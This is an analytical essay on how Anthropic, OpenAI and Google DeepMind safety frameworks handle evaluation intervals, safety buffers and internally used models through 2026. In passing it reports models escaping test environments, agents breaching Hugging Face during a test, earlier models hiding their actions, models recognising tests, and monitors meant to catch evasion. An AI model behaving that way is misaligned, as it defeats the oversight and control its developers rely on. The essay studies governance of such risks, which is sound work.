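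Still, a time clause is better than none, and Anthropic's 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 gave reason to think that a few months could matter. The company's teams informally estimated what another three months of better elicitation might do without any more pretraining. They put the chance that the model would cross the warning line for autonomous replication at about 30%, the chance that it would cross at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also at about 30%, and the chance for cyberattacks at 5%. The company was still revising the lines, but a 30% chance is far too high for it to rely only on a multiple of computation to decide when to evaluate again.

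A clause that relies on judgement can trigger an evaluation sooner than a fixed interval would, if someone exercises that judgement. OpenAI's "major algorithmic breakthrough" clause would plausibly cover a new RL technique the first time the company used it, but probably not the third. Its broader promise to catch "any non-trivial capability change" explicitly covers the example, but someone has to suspect a change before testing for it.

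OpenAI described a hypothetical case of how this might work. Its Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model, updates its forecasts, and finds that a model still in training will probably reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, and the company halts further training of that model until it has safeguards that bring the risk down. The company crosses no multiple of computation, so the halt depends on the team looking for better prompts and the leadership listening to it.

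Anthropic's version 2.2 also said that the Responsible Scaling Officer "may" order a full assessment at any time, but it did not require this. If the officer had decided that the RL stage was unimportant, Anthropic could have delayed the assessment without breaking the rule.

### The safety buffer

Tests run at intervals can miss a dangerous ability that appears between them. To reduce this risk, a company can design its tests so that a model triggers them well before it becomes dangerous. The gap between those two points is called the safety buffer. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6× in effective compute, larger than the 4× interval between its tests.

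Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, so the warning tests should trigger at 1 unit. In the worst case, the company tests the model just before it reaches 1 unit and finds nothing. The next test, at just under 4 units, triggers the warning. Effective compute can then still grow by a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue during testing.

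Google DeepMind set its safety buffer equal to its evaluation interval, which was 6× in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. It would design tests that it was confident a model would pass, triggering a warning, before the model came within that distance of a Critical Capability Level. If a model at 1 unit of effective compute narrowly avoids triggering the warning, the next test comes at just under 6 units, when the model may be about to reach the Critical Capability Level. In that worst case, almost no time remains to run the tests and respond, unless the tests trigger the warning earlier than required.

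OpenAI relied on forecasts and did not specify a buffer. Its stronger security and its limits on deployment applied if a model reached the High level or if the company forecast that it would. An accurate forecast would give OpenAI more notice than a test result.

A buffer measured in computation is also unreliable during the RL stage. If one unit of RL improves a model as much as a sevenfold increase in pretraining, the model can go from just below the warning line to beyond the dangerous level in one step. Google DeepMind's interval of three months of fine-tuning was meant to allow for this, but it requires predicting what three months of fine-tuning will achieve.

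The more basic problem is that nobody knows how large a given buffer is. To build a 6× buffer, testers need to know how a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute would score on their tests. Because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet, they have to extrapolate from weaker models, but some abilities improve slowly for a long time and then quickly.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed figure, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer it needed. Under the replacement rule, as worded in Version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely available methods of improving it. This included some headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it in the months after the test. Anthropic added that estimating such future effects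 was "very difficult given the state of research today", and that its forecasts would be informal.

This is probably a more honest account of what testers can do, but it is harder to check. An outsider could have asked Anthropic how it knew its buffer was 6×, and might have learned something from a poor answer. It is much less clear what an outsider could ask about "surprising advances".

But the old number also had a loophole. If a model set off the tests and Anthropic concluded that they were too cautious because the real buffer was greater than 6×, the company could write new tests and continue training. It first had to confirm that the model was not close to the dangerous level and update the policy, which required the board's approval.

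### Anthropic's first year under its own rule

Anthropic published the revised policy on 15 October 2024, along with an account of how well it had followed the old one. It said that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations might have left out basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

The three-day delay was minor, but anyone could identify it only because the company had set itself a date. If a company promised only to test "regularly", it would be hard to say when a test was late, and the company would have nothing specific to admit.

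The weak elicitation matters more, because the scheme of intervals and buffers depends on each test measuring the model's ability reasonably well. If testers underestimate that ability by more than the buffer allows, testing at every 2× or 4× increase in computation will not make up for the error.

In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened its time interval from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. This explanation is reasonable given what Anthropic had just admitted about elicitation.

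Anthropic didn't have to choose between frequent and thorough testing. It already allowed testing in stages, so it could have kept a short test every three months and required a thorough one every six. It could also have hired more testers. The time clause has to cover RL and other improvements that use little computation, so doubling the interval weakened the rule where multiples of computation are least useful.

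Under version 2.2, Anthropic would start a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements had accumulated, and "ideally" finish it within about a month. A model could therefore go around seven months between conclusions about its dangers, if its effective compute did not quadruple in the meantime and the Responsible Scaling Officer saw no reason to intervene.

Critics of the 2024 revision also complained more broadly that conditions which had once depended on the results of particular tests now depended on judgements made inside the company, ultimately by a chief executive with a strong commercial interest in going ahead. This criticism has some merit. In 2023 Anthropic had set a pass mark of 50% on a list of tasks for autonomous replication, a threshold anyone could understand. But the contrast is easy to exaggerate, because the 2023 policy did not specify all its tests in full and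 Anthropic's staff always had to interpret the results.

### What became of the intervals

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework still used the 4× multiple to identify models "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. A model below that multiple and with less than six months of improvements needed no further testing. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the Risk Reports have set Anthropic's regular evaluation deadline.

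OpenAI dropped the 2× rule when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. It replaced the rule with automated "scalable" evaluations, which it could run more often, and more detailed checks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the detailed checks help ensure that the automated evaluations measure the right things.

Google DeepMind removed both its intervals in version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, around the time it had planned to have the first version in place. It now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities", and to assess risks before and during training "where appropriate". It kept the early-warning tests and the idea of a buffer, and said it might test more often if progress was fast enough to make the buffer inadequate.

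## Anthropic's policy: internal models are covered when the company judges their risk to be significantly higher

Anthropic's May 2025 policy could require the company to stop a training run. The version in force since July 2026, which still appears to be the latest, mainly requires it to publish analyses of its models. This version covers an internal model only once Anthropic either judges it to be significantly riskier than the models already analysed or uses it for large-scale autonomous research.

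### Staff use and training under version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if, for example, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. Each level had a Deployment Standard to protect against misuse and a Security Standard to protect against theft of the model's weights.

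The Deployment Standards applied to employees as well as customers, so Anthropic treated staff use as a kind of deployment. But Anthropic could give "trusted users" a version of a model with fewer safeguards if it defined who qualified and showed that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and restricted access, provided equivalent assurance.

Such controls mainly address misuse by people, and version 2.2 had a separate rule for models that might sabotage their work. If a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. The duty depended on the model's abilities, so it applied whether or not Anthropic released the model.

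Version 2.2 of the policy even covered models that nobody was using. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the safeguards it needed. Read literally, this rule applied to checkpoints, since they are stored models.

The policy also limited what Anthropic could train. Suppose model A turned out to need ASL-3 security, and Anthropic needed two months to put that security in place. In the meantime, the company could not train another model as capable as A. Engineers would compare any model B in pretraining with A. If B matched A in effective compute, Anthropic would pause B's training until the security was in place and the company had established that it was sufficient for B. If even temporary measures could not protect A, Anthropic would delete A's weights.

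The pause depended only on security, so Anthropic could continue training without the ASL-3 protections against misuse. The comparison took place during pretraining, so it was poorly suited to catching abilities that appear during RL. Once Anthropic had ASL-3 security in place, this clause could no longer require a pause. Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 requirements, but it promised to do so before training any model that needed them.

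### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pause and the fixed testing intervals. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If one company paused while the others carried on, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

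Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. The company expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

The old thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that model. The Risk Reports look like an extension of that practice.

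Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his own view in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This point is fair, since the old pause was never as binding as many readers supposed.

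The new policy relies more openly on reputation. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that these goals are not hard commitments and that Anthropic says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

The collective action argument is a good reason not to promise a pause that would apply even if competitors kept training, but a much weaker reason to drop the rules on testing. A company that stops training for three months may fall behind, but one that tests a model for a few days before staff use it loses very little, even if its competitors don't.

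Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has built, or is about to build, a model past its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon do the same. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic would delay until it could too.

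These promises became more relevant on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. But each promise requires strong evidence about other companies, which is hard to get while those companies use their best models only internally. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, though it would have been free to do so without that statement.

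### The clauses on internal models

The main rules for internal models are now in section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each Risk Report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model. It covers an internally deployed model if, by the time of publication, Anthropic has determined that:

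1. the model could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated research and development, and
2. those risks significantly exceed the risks of the models in an earlier Risk Report.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. "High-stakes misalignment" concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. A model only needs to be capable of posing such a risk, even if it has never misbehaved. The second condition is harder to meet, and Anthropic doesn't define "significantly".

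Anthropic's policy always covers internal models that the company is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This removes some of the company's discretion, but what counts as fully autonomous is still open to interpretation. An agent that edits code all night might not count if an engineer reviews the changes in the morning, even if she approves nearly all of them.

The conditions apply only to models that are "internally deployed", another term that Anthropic leaves undefined. A checkpoint in the middle of an RL run is not covered while the company is only training and testing it, however capable it is. If the team starts to rely on work the checkpoint does, the checkpoint is probably internally deployed, and Anthropic then has to judge its risk.

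Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an "off-cycle" analysis of an individual model if it publicly releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if an internal model meets the two conditions. The analysis of an internal model is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model meets them. For this purpose, Anthropic compares the model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the safety document it publishes with a new model) or elsewhere.

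The 30-day clause repeats the two conditions but leaves out the sentence about autonomous research. This could mean that a model doing such research must appear in the next Risk Report but needs no analysis before then. Or section 3.1 may treat every such model as meeting the two conditions, in which case the 30-day clause would apply.

On the first reading, the public could wait 213 days to learn that a model had started large-scale autonomous research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July. If a model had started such research on 16 July, Anthropic could have left it for the next report, due by 14 February 2027.

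### How the trigger changed between February and July

Anthropic revised version 3 of its policy four times in under five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed the models it uses for comparison, and by version 3.4 the company had also narrowed the kinds of risk that count.

| | Version 3.0, 24 February | Version 3.1, 2 April | Version 3.4, 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that can bring in an internal model | Those from any of the policy's thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons | The same | Misalignment and automated research |
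| Models used for comparison | Anthropic's public models | Models in an earlier Risk Report | Models in an earlier Risk Report or, for the 30-day analysis, in any public analysis |
| Date that a Risk Report describes | Publication | Publication | Up to 30 days before publication |
| Does the 30-day clause cover all large-scale autonomous research? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Anthropic probably narrowed the list of risks in version 3.3, of 26 May, when according to the changelog it refined its "approach to off-cycle updates". The changelog does not mention the removal of chemical and biological weapons from the internal trigger, either in the entry for version 3.3 or among the five changes listed for version 3.4, so people who rely on it to follow the policy could easily have missed the removal.

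The new basis for comparison has mixed effects. Under version 3.0, an internal model was covered if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. Now, once a Risk Report has covered an unusually risky internal model, the next one is covered only if it is significantly riskier than that model. But the baseline rises only when Anthropic publishes a new analysis, so the risk added by ten minor upgrades since the last one is counted together, even if no single upgrade was significant.

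Anthropic said the coverage date lets it write more thorough reports without having to add very recent developments at short notice. That is reasonable for a long document, but a month is a long time in AI development, as the blogger thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writing about the August edition.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic must produce a new risk analysis if it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose chemical or biological risks it has already analysed. A greater chemical or biological risk no longer triggers a new analysis if only Anthropic's staff use the model.

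Anthropic's argument for narrowing its security standard in May 2025 could also justify its paying less attention to internal use. It argued that catastrophes from this kind of misuse mostly involve large numbers of people with access to a model without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

Other parts of the policy also partly make up for the limited coverage of internal models. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for AI systems with the relevant abilities, and does not restrict this promise to public models. If Anthropic includes an internal model in a Risk Report because of misalignment risk, it must also assess the model for the other dangers.

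The gap therefore concerns models that are more dangerous only in chemistry or biology. For example, Anthropic could train a drug-design model that is far better at designing molecules than any released model but no better at AI research. The company's scientists could use it under supervision for a year without the policy requiring Anthropic to publish any analysis of whether the model could help design a toxin.

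Internal access also isn't always as small or as closely controlled as the argument assumes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are not anonymous customers, but this is far more use than one would expect from a handful of trusted researchers. The public learned about the gap from the August Risk Report. This suggests that the reports are useful and that leaving a category of risk out of them is unwise.

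### No fixed schedule for testing

Version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to test a model at any particular point in training or before staff start to use it. A Risk Report must include the results of capability and alignment evaluations for each model it covers, and Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. But an internal model is covered only if Anthropic has determined that it is significantly riskier, and the company needs evidence to determine that.

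This problem is worse because the policy does not specify what evidence Anthropic must gather first, and in practice the evidence can be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed the February 2026 Risk Report, found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative. The company had based its conclusion about its models' research ability mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Their opinions are useful because they use the models every day, but they are judging their own employer's products.

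In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic says it does pre-deployment testing "before releasing new models". It may well run the same tests before internal use, but it does not promise that in this document.

The requirement to approve decisions is nearly as loose. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. These could include letting staff use a new model, but Anthropic doesn't specify which decisions are relevant. If the company deploys a covered model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This review could inform later decisions, but it happens after the model has been deployed.

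### When the 30 days begin

Suppose Anthropic's staff start using a new model on 1 March, and it seems at first to be a modest improvement. By the middle of April the model is doing much of the work on the next training run, and on 15 April Anthropic determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those the company has already analysed in public. The off-cycle analysis is due by 15 May, 75 days after staff first used the model.

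Only 30 of those days come from the deadline. The other 45 are the time Anthropic took to decide that the extra risk was significant, and the policy sets no limit on that time. If the company had decided this on 1 June, the analysis would have been due on 1 July, 122 days after the first use. If it had decided that the extra risk was not significant, it would not have had to produce an analysis.

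There is a case for starting the deadline when the company determines that a model's risk is significantly higher. A company can't analyse a risk it hasn't noticed, and some risks become apparent only when people use a model for real work. Starting the deadline on the first day would also produce many reports on models that turn out to be unremarkable.

But Anthropic could avoid those reports and still set a deadline for the determination, such as the day before internal use begins, then reconsider as it learned more. Under the current policy, the longer Anthropic takes to decide, the later its analysis is due. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the date of its determination, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether an analysis is late.

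In addition, the 30-day clause only requires Anthropic to publish an analysis. While Anthropic writes it, staff can keep using the model, and the clause requires no extra safeguards. In the example, the public gets the analysis in mid-May, but by then the model may have finished helping to train its successor.

### What Anthropic has done in practice

Before giving staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review, as Delaney and colleagues describe. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect that day, did not require this review. The review came at the right time, before the model had access to anything important.

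On 7 April, the day of the announcement and 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had decided on the first day of internal use that the model was significantly riskier than its public models, the 30-day analysis would have been due on 26 March, and the update would have been 12 days late. If it decided on 8 March or later, the update was on time. Anthropic did not have to disclose the date of any such decision.

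The update also describes how Anthropic oversaw the training itself by evaluating its RL environments, monitoring the training data and testing whether its monitoring of RL could be fooled. In a risk summary from the same period, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of a model had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing, and that it hoped to reduce the rate of concerning behaviour during training. System cards also report tests on several checkpoints, including an early one of Claude Opus 4. Only testing before release can provide this kind of information, and Anthropic has collected it without a rule on when it must do so.

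The August Risk Report went further by covering Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both models "heavily", including for coding, and saw a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

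A rule that required testing only before release would never have applied to Model 2, so the model's inclusion in the report is good evidence that the newer approach can work. It doesn't show that the two conditions required its inclusion, because Anthropic may also include models voluntarily. It also doesn't show how many of the other exploratory models staff were using, or how Anthropic decided that those models posed no significantly greater risk.

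In the same report, Anthropic concluded that misalignment was more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. If so, it is odd that the policy covers public models automatically, while coverage of most internal models depends on the company's judgement of their risk. Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", which Axios attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

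The August report also describes Anthropic's review process before internal deployment. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes to them, generally in a later Risk Report. If the review counts as one of these safeguards, the company could still drop it but would have to report doing so, and the public might not find out for months.

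Outside reviewers could check some of this. Version 3.4 requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information an outside expert would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at other times. It had not requested one for the August report, and thezvi recommended that it request one for the next.

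### Changes since August 2026

Most of the changes Anthropic has announced since the August report are to its practice, not the text of the policy. After its models got out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations, the company paused external tests of this kind on unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had resumed them after adding safeguards, including a new classifier. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. These safeguards protect against what a model might do during testing, a risk that section 3.1 doesn't address.

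In October, Anthropic completed one of its Roadmap goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared this system with the results of its public bug bounties. Better classifiers help wherever Anthropic runs them, but they don't restore the missing trigger for internal models.

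Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator inside the company could see a model months before its release and might notice if a determination was overdue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. He described the company's voluntary measures as first steps that he hoped to formalise over time, so for now the company could presumably withdraw them easily.

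Anthropic has slowed its training again, although no rule appears to have required it to. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, to January 2027. The company will then review its progress on safety and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. Under version 2.2, a pause would have ended when Anthropic met a security standard it had set in advance. Because this delay depends on the company's own judgment, Anthropic can consider a wider range of problems, but outsiders have less to check.

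On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it doesn't by itself stop staff from using them. The longer it lasts, the more of Anthropic's most capable models will exist only inside the company. Whether the public gets an analysis of them will then depend mostly on the determination in section 3.1.

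## OpenAI's framework: from safeguards at release to a review at each stage

OpenAI's framework mostly determines which safeguards a model needs and when, while Anthropic's policy now mostly determines what the company has to publish. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers some models that only OpenAI's staff use and, in exceptional cases, a model still in training. Since August 2026, OpenAI has announced much stricter rules for both, but in blog posts rather than in the framework.

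### Which systems version 2 covers

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. (Such a report sets out how a model could cause severe harm and how well the planned protections would prevent it.) OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

- "every frontier model" that it plans to deploy externally
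- "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that represents a substantial advance in capability
- an existing model whose conditions of deployment change so much that the earlier reports no longer fit, for instance because OpenAI releases its weights
- an incremental update or a distilled model (derived from a larger one) with an unexpectedly large increase in capability

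OpenAI's framework counts use inside the company as "deployment", at least for agents. An agent that edits OpenAI's code overnight is covered if it runs on a checkpoint well ahead of the company's earlier models. If the checkpoint is only slightly better, coverage may depend on whether the agent's access to the code counts as a significant change. A model that employees use only through a chat window may fit none of the framework's examples until OpenAI plans to release it, although the general definition could still include it. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

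A separate clause of OpenAI's framework covers models in training. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before external deployment, the company will "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" and apply the framework to that. The beta framework's 2× rule had made testing during training routine, but version 2 requires OpenAI to test a checkpoint only if it already forecasts such a risk.

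Testing one well-chosen checkpoint late in training may be more informative than testing several early ones, so the change may have some benefit. But the clause depends on the forecast. If an RL stage makes a model much better at hacking than anyone predicted, nobody will have selected a checkpoint to test, and the framework requires no test until OpenAI wants to deploy the model.

OpenAI must run automated tests on every covered model before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report, and the group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper investigation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testing this version suits internal deployment well, because researchers often use models with few refusals.

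### High models inside the company

Under the framework's general rule, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI then lists specific safeguards for each of the three dangers it tracks. At the High level, the list comes to this:

| High capability in | During training and testing | In internal deployment | In external deployment |
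|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls | Security controls | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment if the deployment is large-scale | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Security controls | Security controls |

A High model in training therefore has some protection, because OpenAI promises security controls during development. These controls include restricted access, logging and continuous monitoring for intrusions. OpenAI intends them to protect against theft and misuse of the model by insiders as well as outsiders. But they do not require OpenAI to find out whether the model itself might sabotage its work.

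The general rule and the list are hard to reconcile for internal deployment. If staff use counts as deployment, the general rule requires sufficient safeguards for every High model that staff use. But apart from the security controls, the list requires safeguards against misuse only when OpenAI deploys a model externally. OpenAI could argue that limiting access to vetted employees is itself a safeguard, since the framework accepts "trust-based access" as a reason to think that misuse is unlikely. This argument is fair for biological weapons, at least while there are few users.

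For AI self-improvement, OpenAI sets the High level at a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The framework requires only security controls at this level. The case for requiring so little is weak, because such a model poses its distinctive risks mainly inside the company, where it can help build its successor. OpenAI describes the High level as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety work needed for the Critical level. That explains why it requires less at High, but it leaves the company free to use the model on its most sensitive work before that safety work is finished.

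Other provisions narrow the gap. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It also applies the stricter rules for Critical models to models that it forecasts will become Critical. And it lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a "potential response" for a High model that can carry out a long attack without human direction, whichever of the three dangers is involved.

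At the Critical level, OpenAI's written framework covers models still in development. In all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it had not specified any as of April 2025.

### The provisions on misalignment

Only the cybersecurity row mentions misalignment, and OpenAI gives a good reason for including it there. A model that is good at hacking and can act alone for a long time might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

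But that danger can arise before internal deployment is "large-scale", a term OpenAI leaves undefined. A single agent with access to the training cluster could do more damage than chatbots used by a thousand employees. The clause also doesn't clearly apply to agents in training or testing, however many there are. The OpenAI agents that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could have fully complied with the clause without applying it to them.

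The framework is also permissive about what counts as a sufficient safeguard. OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims, provided that together they deal with every plausible route to severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own.
- It has good values and applies them in unfamiliar situations.
- It understands and follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems reliably detect and stop harmful actions.
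- The surrounding system gives the model no means of doing harm.

OpenAI can test claims about oversight and restricted access fairly directly. It suggests training a deliberately hostile agent and checking whether the monitors catch it. Claims about the model's values are much harder to support. The proposed evidence includes tests in which the model shows few signs of deception, and earlier deployments in which nobody noticed a serious problem. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would produce the same evidence. The rise in o3's remarks about being tested makes this a practical concern.

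OpenAI calls these examples illustrative, and the Safety Advisory Group could reject a weak case. The framework also lists undermining safeguards as a capability to study and says that any case for a High model should hold up against that capability. But the framework would still let a company under pressure rest its case on the model's apparent alignment, the claim outsiders would find hardest to check.

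Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must remain more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal who can't use OpenAI's model could use the competitor's, but not for sabotage inside OpenAI, because a competitor's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer to work with.

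### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and makes the final decision on each deployment, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It can also act without consulting the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board can demand reports and reverse the leadership's decisions.

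The same people decide on internal and external deployments, but they face different pressures. Customers and independent researchers will soon find any obvious mistake in OpenAI's assessment of a released model. When only staff use the model, OpenAI's leadership still gets faster research, and few outsiders ever learn that there was a decision to make. The framework promises public information about "major deployments", but OpenAI's separate commitment to publish its findings with each frontier release suggests that it meant external ones.

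Employees can partly make up for this. They may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the framework, which OpenAI promises to track and investigate.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to satisfy new laws. It describes how the company meets California's rules on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI (2026) said it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

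The new framework applies to externally deployed models. It applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", which OpenAI doesn't specify, and only for risks that come from circumventing oversight. For example, an internal model's ability to help someone make a pathogen does not bring it within the framework. Anthropic narrowed its trigger for internal models in a similar way at around the same time.

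The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller-scale harm. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer framework includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that escaped from a company's network could plausibly cause harm on this smaller scale long before it could cause "severe" harm. OpenAI also counts harm from developing or storing a model, not only from deploying it.

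The framework's duties are narrower than its definition. OpenAI says that its risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, but it requires evaluations before deployment. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)", which implies that someone approves further training. If the risk is too high, the only stated consequence is that OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added sufficient protections, and OpenAI does not say that it would stop training.

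OpenAI divides loss of control, the danger most relevant to internal models, into three tiers. At the middle tier, a model can reliably evade detection in a range of tests, even when monitors read its written reasoning. At the top tier, monitors cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except for risks related to AI self-improvement, and warns that they could change substantially. The framework covers internal use only for loss of control, whose thresholds OpenAI has not settled.

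OpenAI's framework deals sensibly with changes after the first assessment. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has good reason to think the original case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The framework's examples include further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, and new connections to OpenAI's own systems that materially increase the risk. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, though it may skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

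### Monitoring in training and testing from August 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, and after finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI began to apply safeguards based on what a model was doing, whether or not it planned to deploy the model. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, OpenAI also required monitoring of all other tool use.

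This rule covers much of what version 2 left out. It applies from the start to agents in RL runs and in tests, and nobody first has to find that the model is High or decide whether its work amounts to deployment. Engineers know whether a model has tools. They still have to judge whether it is as capable as Sol, but comparing it with a model they already have is easier than forecasting whether it could cause a catastrophe.

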